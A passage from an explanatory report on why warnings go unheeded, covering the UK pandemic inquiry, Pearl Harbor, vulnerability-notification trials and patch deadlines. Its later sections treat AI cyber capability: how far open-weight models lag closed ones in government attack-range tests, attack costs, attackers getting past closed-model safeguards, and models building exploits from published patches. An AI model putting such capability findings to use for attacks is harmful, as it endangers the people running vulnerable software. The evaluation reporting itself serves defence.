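During that year the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, told the inquiry that this had helped with Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people and learned more about its supply chains. The preparations probably did help, but they did not provide a system for testing or isolating people. Hallett points out that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer.

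The board's existence may have done some harm by making the work look further advanced than it was. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, said he had been reassured that "essentially everything was in hand" because there was a structure to deal with it. Few outsiders could correct that impression. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus, and the association representing councils did not obtain the report until 2020, after another body went to court.

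Planning for influenza left the UK without a plan suited to a new disease that was both dangerous and widespread. Public Health England expected a few hundred cases at most of rare and dangerous infections, and it did not plan mass testing or contact tracing for influenza. No exercise in any of the four nations had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Officials had begun to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but the Department of Health paused the study to free staff for other work.

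South Korea had prepared differently from Britain after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. It added isolation beds and organised a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When COVID-19 reached the country in January 2020, it was soon finding and isolating cases. This shows that such preparation was possible at the time, but not how many deaths the same measures would have prevented in Britain, which differed in many other ways.

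Britain should have acted on the 14 unfinished lessons even though it had planned for the wrong disease, influenza. In any severe pandemic, hospitals need spare capacity and care homes need a way to cope with patients discharged early. Completing the influenza plans would have given Britain a better start, although those plans would still have lacked mass testing.

Hallett recommended holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publishing the findings within three months and a plan of action within six. In June 2025, the UK Government (2025) reported progress on these recommendations and marked another recommendation, on publishing reports about preparedness, as closed. Closing it is weak evidence of readiness, since Hallett had complained that reports from the earlier exercises had become "an end in themselves".

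### Signals, noise and hindsight

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic argument against judging officials too harshly. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and officials knew that war was close. Wohlstetter called evidence that pointed to the coming attack "signals" and the mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing "noise". The difference became obvious only after the attack on 7 December. In September, for instance, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu for the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. The request looks decisive now, but Japanese agents were also reporting on other ports, and there were good reasons to expect an attack in South East Asia.

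Her account also describes a failure to check how a warning had been understood. When Washington warned its commanders in late November, the army in Hawaii took sabotage to be the main danger and parked its aircraft close together so that guards could watch them. This made them easy targets from the air. The commander reported that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody in Washington told him that he had misunderstood.

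Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated the outcome they had been told about as more likely than other readers did, even though they were asked to judge as if they did not know it. Investigators also know the outcome. The House committee's staff already knew which storm had caused the disaster when they reviewed more than 500,000 pages on Katrina.

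The institutions in these cases had many other warnings and emergencies to deal with. NHS Digital issued 39 security alerts between March and May 2017, so a hospital's computer staff had to pick out the ones about WannaCry from the rest. FEMA had chosen 25 disaster scenarios to study. The Cabinet Office had dealt with at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that forced it to change its priorities. A departure from the European Union without a deal was also a forecast danger, and it had a known date. It did not happen in 2019, but officials could not have known that when they moved staff away from pandemic planning.

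Wohlstetter's argument about noise explains only part of these failures. FEMA chose a hurricane in New Orleans as the first of its 25 scenarios, and the British prime minister called pandemic influenza the greatest risk the country faced. In both cases officials had recognized the threat and written down what needed doing, so noise cannot explain why they left the work unfinished. Noise better explains the neglect of coronaviruses, and perhaps why hospitals overlooked an alert.

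Inquiries follow failures, so they cannot show how often institutions act on warnings, but investigators can partly make up for this by comparing the organisations that suffered with those that did not. The National Audit Office made this comparison after the WannaCry attack and found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, although infected trusts tended to be larger. Luck also played a part, since 29 of the 34 infected trusts were in two regions that WannaCry reached early in the day, before a security researcher found a way to stop it that evening. At least 54 of the 88 trusts that had failed their inspections were not infected.

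The most useful comparison would have been between trusts that had installed the patch by 12 May and those that had not, but this was impossible because nobody had collected the figures before the attack.

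## Experiments and before-and-after studies of warnings and deadlines

Security researchers can use randomised trials to compare owners who were warned with owners who were not, which was impossible after WannaCry. They scan the internet for vulnerable systems, warn a random selection of the owners and scan again to see who has fixed the problem. In the main trials, warnings raised the share of owners who did by between almost zero and 47 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on whether anyone read the message and whether ignoring it could cost them money.

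### Telling operators which machines to fix

Durumeric and colleagues ran an early trial of warnings during the Heartbleed emergency of 2014. Three weeks after the flaw became public, they looked up contact addresses for the networks that still had vulnerable servers, leaving out printers and other devices that owners probably could not patch yet. They emailed a random half of the 4,648 contacts nine days before the other half. After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the contacts they had emailed had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8 per cent of those not yet emailed.

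Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks, and all 17 operators who answered a survey said they already knew about it and had made some repairs. But many had overlooked the remaining machines or did not control them. The emails listed the specific machines that were vulnerable, and news reports could not.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tried the same approach with three less famous problems: industrial equipment that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that blocked connections over the older internet addressing system but not the newer one (IPv6), and servers that attackers were using to flood victims with traffic. Detailed emails sent directly to network operators worked best. Within two weeks, up to 18 per cent of those operators had fixed at least one industrial system or firewall, about 11 percentage points more than without a warning. The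 firewall result is less certain because the researchers felt obliged to warn every owner, so they could only compare it with the weeks before the emails.

Sending the list to US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, had no detectable effect, probably because the team did not pass it on. The messages also did not help with the servers that attackers were using to flood victims with traffic. Other people had already warned administrators about such servers, in campaigns like the one that *Exit from Hell?* describes. The owners who still had the fault in 2016 were therefore disproportionately people who had ignored a warning or never received one, so a trial on them is weak evidence about the effect of a first warning.

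The effect also wore off quickly. From the fifth day, operators who had received a message about firewalls made repairs no faster than the comparison group. A second email a month later had no measurable effect, and most operators who fixed something left other machines exposed.

### Reports that nobody opened

*Hey, You Have a Problem*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes a trial with 44,790 vulnerable websites in early 2016. Nearly all ran old versions of WordPress, a program for building websites, and their owners only had to install an update. The other 925 had flaws in their own code or in scripts from other companies that somebody had to write a fix for. The researchers randomly divided the sites into five groups. They sent warnings for four groups, using a different channel for each: standard addresses such as "webmaster@", the registered owner of the web address, the hosting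 company, or an outside body such as a national emergency team. The fifth group received no warning.

After a month, 25.8 per cent of the warned WordPress sites were safe, compared with 23.3 per cent of the unwarned ones. Many owners were updating WordPress anyway. The warnings made more difference to the 925 other sites, whose owners had probably not known about the flaws. Among these, 12.6 per cent of the warned sites became safe, compared with 2.2 per cent of the unwarned ones. Nine of the 93 repairs came from a single correction to a script that, by chance, only warned sites used. Without those nine, the figure for warned sites is about 11 per cent.

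People opened only 5.8 per cent of the 35,832 reports. About 40 per cent of the sites with opened reports then became safe, which is 2.3 per cent of all the warned sites. This is close to the 2.5-point gain for WordPress, so the small number of readers could explain most of the disappointing result. The comparison is rough, because some readers would have updated without a warning and other recipients may have acted on the email alone.

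Many of the messages were never delivered or opened. For half of the WordPress sites in the group contacted through standard addresses, every email bounced. The registers of web addresses listed no contact for about a fifth of the sites in another group. Five hosting companies responsible for 2,082 of the sites did not open any reports, and neither did ten of the 20 national emergency teams. Writing to registered owners worked best for WordPress. USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2016) gives the corrected gain from this method as 13.8 per cent over the unwarned group, a relative increase that amounts to only 3.2 percentage points.

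A follow-up trial with more than 24,000 web addresses, *Didn't You Hear Me?*, investigated why warnings achieve so little. Letters, telephone calls and social media sometimes worked better than email, but the researchers sent only 364 such messages across ten groups, too few to measure how much better. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding contacts for thousands of affected parties as even harder than reporting a flaw to the software's makers.

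Google has a more reliable channel. When it detects a hijacked website, it can put a warning in its search results, have browsers warn visitors, and write to owners who have registered with its service for website managers. In records of 760,935 hijackings from 2014 and 2015, 43 per cent of sites recovered when Google used only the search warning, 55 per cent when browsers also showed a warning, and more than 75 per cent when Google contacted the owner directly. Google did not assign the warnings at random, and people who register with such a service probably look after their sites better than most, so the figures may exaggerate the benefit of direct contact.

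### Letters, lawyers and fines

The largest effect came from a 2019 trial in Germany, reported in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020). The trial covered 4,754 websites that used Google Analytics to count visitors without turning on the setting that hides part of each visitor's internet address. A German court had ruled that this broke data protection law. The researchers varied whether the owner received a letter or an email, who appeared to have sent it, and what it said about the consequences. The table shows the share of owners who had corrected the problem about five weeks later, before any reminder.

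| What varied | Version | Owners who corrected the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Letter | 44.4% |
| | Email | 33.7% |
| Sender | University law group | 45.0% |
| | Private citizen | 40.1% |
| | University computer science group | 38.6% |
| Message | Breaks the law and may bring a fine | 49.9% |
| | Breaks the law | 43.4% |
| | Harms visitors' privacy | 30.4% |
| No message | | 7% |

Calling the problem illegal raised the response by 13 points over an appeal to privacy, and mentioning fines added another 6.5. The sender mattered less, and only the difference between the lawyers and the computer scientists was statistically significant. By the end of the trial, after one reminder, 56.6 per cent of the owners who had received a message had corrected the problem, compared with 9.2 per cent of those who had not. Among those who had received one, the rate ranged from 33.9 per cent for emails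 from the computer scientists about privacy to 76.3 per cent for letters from the lawyers that mentioned fines.

Seven months later, only 3.5 per cent of the corrected sites were breaking the rule again.

These results are so much better than those for WordPress partly because the German team collected every address by hand. Only 3.5 per cent of its emails and 5.8 per cent of its letters came back, although spam filters may have deleted other emails without returning them. At 75 seconds a site, checking the 7,979 sites on the original list took at least 166 hours. The team also offered owners a website for testing whether their correction had worked, and about half used it. The website was probably not the main cause of the high response, because Maass and colleagues report that a similar tool had only a small effect when Cetin, Ganán and colleagues (2017), in *Make notifications great again*,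 gave it to operators of faulty name servers.

The problem was also unusually easy to fix. Half of the owners who used the testing website and corrected the problem did so within about two hours of their first test. More than a third of those who complied just removed Google Analytics, but a hospital could not remove its patient records system. The researchers left out public bodies because the fines did not apply to them, so the trial cannot show how a government department would react to the same letter.

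| Trial | What needed fixing | Measured after | Warned | Not warned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | Heartbleed | 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points |
| Li and colleagues, best message | Exposed industrial systems and firewalls | 2 weeks | Up to 18% | About 7% | About 11 points |
| Stock and colleagues | Old versions of WordPress | 1 month | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 points |
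| Stock and colleagues | Flaws in individual sites | 1 month | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 points |
| Maass and colleagues | Illegal privacy setting | 2 months | 56.6% | 9.2% | 47.4 points |

The top two rows count operators who fixed at least one machine, so they overstate how many machines became safe. The other rows count whole sites or their owners.

### Two waves of patching

Researchers cannot ethically start an attack, so none of these trials can show what happens when one begins. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, was able to observe what happened when a real one did. On 30 July 2002 the makers of OpenSSL announced a flaw that let attackers take over a web server, and released a repair within the hour. Rescorla selected 891 servers and tested them at least twice a day. On 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, someone reported Slapper, a worm that used the flaw to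 spread from server to server.

During the first four weeks, the percentage of servers still vulnerable after *t* days closely followed the curve

V(t) = 60 + 36e^(−0.11t).

The 36 represents servers whose administrators were going to respond to the announcement, and the number of these still vulnerable halved about every six days. The 60 represents servers whose administrators did not respond, and it stayed almost constant over time. After two weeks, 68 per cent of all the servers were still vulnerable, and nearly 60 per cent were when Slapper appeared.

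A second wave of repairs followed the worm and was on course to leave about 33 per cent of servers unpatched. Rescorla concluded that there were three groups of roughly equal size: people who patch when they hear of a flaw, people who patch when attackers start using it, and people who do neither. The study had no comparison group that had not heard of the worm, but patching had almost stopped weeks before Slapper arrived, so the worm or the publicity about it is by far the most likely cause of the second wave.

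News of the worm went out through the same channels as the original announcement, so many of the administrators who acted in September had probably known about the flaw since July. Some may have had good reason to wait. The first repaired version of OpenSSL contained a new fault that let attackers crash a server, and the developers had to issue another version ten days later. Most people who had installed the first version did not update again. But an administrator who waits for an attack, which is a form of fix on failure, is relying on the worm to reach somebody else's server first.

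Administrators could also have blocked the attack by changing one setting that hardly any visitor needed, but no more than ten did so at any time. In more than 90 per cent of their notices, companies that distributed the software did not explain that this would work. A better warning might have protected some servers whose owners were not ready to install new software.

As with encryption standards, large hosting companies updated many sites at once. After 27 days, 71 per cent of the servers on the smallest networks were still vulnerable, compared with 15 per cent of those at Verio, the largest host in the sample. Another host, Alabanza, did nothing until the worm appeared and then repaired all its servers.

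### Disclosure deadlines for software makers

Administrators depend on software makers for patches, so people who find a flaw often tell the maker privately and set a date on which they will publish it, whether or not a patch is ready. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of flaws to software makers, and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that once a flaw was public, a maker that had not yet released a patch was about two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

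Suppose, for example, that a maker has a 1 per cent chance of finishing a patch on any day. Half of all patches would then take more than 69 days. At 2.5 per cent a day, half would take more than about 27 days. The comparison is not randomised, so part of the effect could come from differences between the flaws that became public early and those that stayed secret. It also measures the effect of publication rather than of a threat to publish, which may work better or worse depending on whether makers believe it.

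Publication also tells attackers about the flaw. Rescorla argued that details should come out within a month of a patch or not at all, since nearly everyone who was going to install the OpenSSL patch had done so by then. But that advice assumes attackers need the published details. If they can find the flaw by comparing the patched and unpatched versions, delaying publication protects few users.

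### Binding dates for federal agencies

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities sets deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are already using. When the catalogue launched in November 2021, Binding Operational Directive 22-01 normally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if the flaw had been catalogued elsewhere before 2021. Companies and local governments can consult the list but do not have to meet its deadlines.

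The security company Bitsight (2024) found that organisations of all kinds took a median of 174 days to deal with flaws on CISA's list and 621 days to deal with others. It also found that federal agencies met the deadlines more often than organisations that the directive did not bind. The gap between the two medians cannot measure the effect of the deadlines, because most of the organisations were free to ignore them. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers have used it and there is a clear remedy, and either fact could make owners act sooner.

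Comparing federal agencies with companies that have the same flaw is fairer, but agencies have different budgets and use different software from most companies. CISA also scans agencies' systems and requires them to report their progress, so they may fix flaws faster because somebody is checking, which was the step missing in the health service before WannaCry. A better study would take flaws that attackers had been using for some time before CISA listed them, and measure whether agencies sped up more than companies after the listing. Even that study could not separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the required reporting.

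Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied quarantine, in which a network cuts off a vulnerable machine until its owner repairs it. They turned to it because ordinary notices had produced disappointing results. Quarantine guarantees that the owner notices the problem and faces immediate consequences for delay, much as website owners did when browser makers rejected SHA-1 certificates.

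### From small repairs to long migrations

The share of warnings that lead to a fix is the share that are read multiplied by the share of readers who act on them. If 95 per cent of the WordPress reports had been read, instead of about 6 per cent, and readers had responded in the same way, 38 per cent of the sites would have become safe. The true gain would be smaller, because people who open such reports are likely to be more careful than those who do not. Even so, better contact details would probably often help more than better wording. AI could do much of the work of finding addresses and answering owners' questions, but there appears to be no published randomised trial of warnings that AI delivers or acts on.

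A visible attack can prompt people to act when an announcement has not, but it comes too late to protect secrets that have already been recorded or an organisation that needs years to prepare. The evidence for binding deadlines is the hardest to interpret, because every authority that sets them also does something else, such as publishing lists, checking compliance or cutting people off.

All the successful trials involved repairs that one person could make in hours or days. A warning can end the start delay, but it doesn't shorten the completion time. The hospital that needs eight years to replace its encryption would finish a year sooner if a letter persuaded it to start today instead of a year from now, but the work would still take eight years. A warning is therefore most useful when it comes early, whereas in most of these trials the owners could still have made the repair in time at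 the end.

There is some direct evidence that warnings work less well for harder tasks. In another randomised trial, researchers asked network operators to block outgoing traffic with forged sender addresses. Blocking it takes more than changing one setting, and it protects other people's networks more than the operator's own. None of the messages raised adoption significantly above the control group's level, although earlier studies without random assignment had found more encouraging results. Some operators said they planned to make the change and asked for training and better instructions. The fact that the work protects others more than the operator may explain the result just as well as its difficulty does.

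A long migration also gives people many chances to stop. If the effect of an email fades within five days, one notice cannot sustain several years of work. Intermediate deadlines may help. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) paid 60 students to proofread three texts over three weeks and fined them for lateness. Students with weekly deadlines found more errors and were less late than those with a single deadline at the end. Replacing a hospital's encryption is a very different task, though, and can be held up by suppliers and budgets. The closest real example is CISA's directive on unsupported network equipment, which sets separate dates for listing devices and removing them. Because it applies to all federal civilian agencies at once, its results will be open to the same doubts as the catalogue's.

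## Defenders' head start in AI: how long it lasts and how much has been used

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Comparisons of AI models suggest that this kind of head start lasts about four to seven months. By 2 November, almost seven months after the programme began, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Two days later, anyone could download a model that matched a leading closed model from June in simulated attacks on company networks.

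### How far open-weight models lag behind

A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people run their own copies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, therefore estimates defenders' preparation time by measuring how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives a gap of four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

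AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography, finding flaws and attacking websites. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for experts with more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model five months older.

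The institute also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time, so its lag on this range was longer than AISI's headline figure. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them, and because a model may stall by losing track of a long plan even if it could manage the next step.

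AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open-weight developers would soon match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two closed models had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a separate test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's browser engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

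Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, each failure would give the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

By December the gap had "broadly held", according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but open-weight models had become much more capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new ranges as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that on a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two. With so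 few attempts, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Neither model could break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run.

The lag varies by measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into indexes of ability. On its general index, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that they were six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

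*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a much shorter lag in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. This is the shortest head start that the release ended, because Kimi also overtook older closed models.

| Open-weight model | What the testers compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
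|---|---|---|---|
| Models of January–September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6–10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4½ months | Faisal |
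| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | Raschka |

### When attackers actually gain the ability

Release dates are only a rough guide to who has which capabilities. Faisal's lag of four and a half months ends with the launch of Moonshot's own service in late October. The lag was about five months for attackers who wanted to run the model privately, because they had to wait for the weights to be released.

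Developers can also use their models before releasing them. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 were found with unreleased models. A developer's own head start is therefore longer than one measured from release dates. A hospital without access to an unreleased model has no head start of its own, though it may benefit from its suppliers' patches.

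Attackers who can get past a closed model's safeguards can use its abilities as soon as they have access to it, without waiting for an open-weight model. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic stated that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview, and gave this as its reason for not releasing such models to the public.

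Test scores can overstate or understate what an attacker could do with a model. AISI's ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds on them may fail against a well-run company. But AISI did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, as a determined attacker might. Cost also matters, because an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. At list prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

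A developer can also weaken one ability and leave the rest alone. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This may be one reason the model was much closer to closed models in general ability than in attacks on networks. Despite the reduction, it did not refuse any of AISI's tasks.

A reasonable estimate of the head start for organisations with early access to Mythos Preview is 211 days, or about seven months, from the programme's launch on 7 April to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. This assumes that Mythos 5, which Kimi matched, was at least as capable as Mythos Preview. It also assumes that a model's skill at attacking networks is a good guide to its skill at finding unknown flaws in code, a skill that AISI's December tests did not measure.

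### Early access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and chose partners that build or maintain software that many others depend on. A repair by one partner can protect millions of people. Anthropic later gave another 150 organisations access to Mythos, according to a headline in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

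In about the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Both companies could fix their own code without asking anyone else.

Anthropic separately used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Many of these depend on volunteers, and a report has further to travel:

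1. A Claude model records a candidate, meaning a suspected flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the project's maintainers.
4. The maintainers write a patch and release it.
5. Users install the patch.

Anthropic also sends some candidates directly to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because they have asked for everything. It normally publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

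Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), an email to a security mailing list, records the main figures as of 22 May. The other May figures come from Anthropic's update from the same day.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after an outside check | 467 | 1,862 |
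| Reported without one | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |

Much of the delay came before any maintainer heard of a flaw. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. They confirmed 6,009 as real, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by this route. Some of the other confirmed flaws were already known, and many were waiting because Anthropic and the firms had too few people to report them. Poireault notes that in October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It then launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

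### How long the backlog would take to clear

In the roughly 5.4 months between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532. This was about 645 new reports and 98 patches a month, so the backlog grew by almost 550 a month. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by 2 November, 629 had a recorded patch and 4,458 did not. At 98 patches a month, maintainers would need roughly 45 months, or until the summer of 2030, to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

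The repairs themselves do not seem to take that long. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If the 4,458 reports were spread evenly over the 680 projects, each project would have six or seven and could fix them one after another in about 13 weeks. That pace is unlikely, because reports are not spread evenly and volunteers have other things to do. But the calculation suggests that most flaws spend far longer waiting for someone to start than being repaired.

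The 45-month figure could be much too high. The dashboard covers flaws of every severity, and maintainers have dealt with the worst ones first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of an estimated 530 serious flaws, or 14 per cent, but only about 2 per cent of the others. The backlog therefore probably contains a larger share of minor flaws than the reports as a whole.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports also went out without an outside check. Some are wrong, and these take up maintainers' time too. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. They rejected 19, or 76 per cent, and confirmed six as flaws of low severity. One project is a poor basis for a general estimate, and the outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, though that figure includes flaws that were already known or that maintainers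 will probably never fix.

The count omits some fixes because maintainers released them without announcing them. Anthropic uses Claude to search for these but expects to miss some. The table below shows how the result would change if curl's rejection rate applied to every unchecked report, if maintainers made one unrecorded fix for every recorded one, and if both were true.

| Assumption | Real flaws unpatched | Patches a month | Months to clear |
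|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as published | 4,458 | 98 | 45 |
| 76% of unchecked reports are false | About 2,000 | 98 | 20 |
| Half of all fixes are unrecorded | About 3,830 | 197 | 19 |
| Both | About 1,380 | 197 | 7 |

Even with both generous assumptions, clearing the backlog would take about as long as the whole head start lasted. Real flaws would still arrive faster than maintainers could patch them, at about 350 a month.

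Duplicates, by contrast, probably make 645 a month too low a figure for distinct new flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found many of its reports described the same flaws as its other reports, and stopped counting these duplicates in November. They had not been removed from the May total. In October Anthropic had spoken of nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, compared with 3,225 on the November dashboard. Most of the duplicates had therefore probably reached maintainers, who had to work out for themselves that they had seen the flaw before.

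A released patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge certificates for a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but each device still needs the new version.

In the meantime, attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, as they can with Windows patches. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 each.

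### Disagreements over the results

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic had already given three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, its count missed some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

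The age of the reports no longer explains much of the shortfall in patches. By 2 November, all 1,596 reports from before 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60 per cent of the reports would still have been unpatched. Duplicates among the early reports could lower that share, but overload and unrecorded fixes must now account for most of the shortfall.

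Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, and it has partly answered the complaint about trust. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash in a public ledger, which lets anyone check later that the details have not changed. This proves that Anthropic had written down the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious. In November, the ledger also left out about 30,000 candidates.

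*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, gives a far lower number of fixes. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, compared them with all 37,966 candidates, and called the result a staggering failure.

The two counts cover almost exactly the same reports. Poireault's breakdown of the ledger lists 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported and 217 that maintainers had fixed. Together these make 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total. The other 412 patches on the dashboard must therefore be almost entirely for flaws that the ledger still lists as reported, most likely because Anthropic waits until it can publish a flaw's details before marking it as fixed. Garrity's records also suggest that 217 is too low. He has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue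 of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, though a single finding can have more than one entry.

The dashboard's 629 is therefore the better estimate of patches. It is fairer to compare that number with the 5,087 reports than with the candidates, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The patch rate is then 12 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent on Garrity's figures. The candidates are still useful for measuring how much of the head start Anthropic itself has used.

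Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings, so the 1,654 duplicates don't support Garrity's further claim that other people were finding the flaws first. The 419 withdrawn entries include flaws that outsiders had already reported, along with mistakes and edited records. Garrity has better support for saying that Anthropic has passed much of the checking to the maintainers it set out to help.

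Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which Garrity takes as evidence that most were of little use to them. That may be true, but, as with Y2K, the harm would also likely be small if defenders had found the flaws first.

The open-source figures also exclude most of the work Glasswing's partners did on their own products. Other businesses patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a tool that searches their code with a publicly available model. That is about 30 times the monthly rate for the open-source reports. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the businesses repairing their own code. An organisation that controls its software and pays people to maintain it can use a head start of a few months, but projects that depend on volunteers have so far used much less of theirs.

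### Shorter warnings: PHP2Shell and OpenSSH

Defenders may have only days to act once someone finds a particular flaw. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, were preparing patches for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. The more serious one let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Researchers had found both in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

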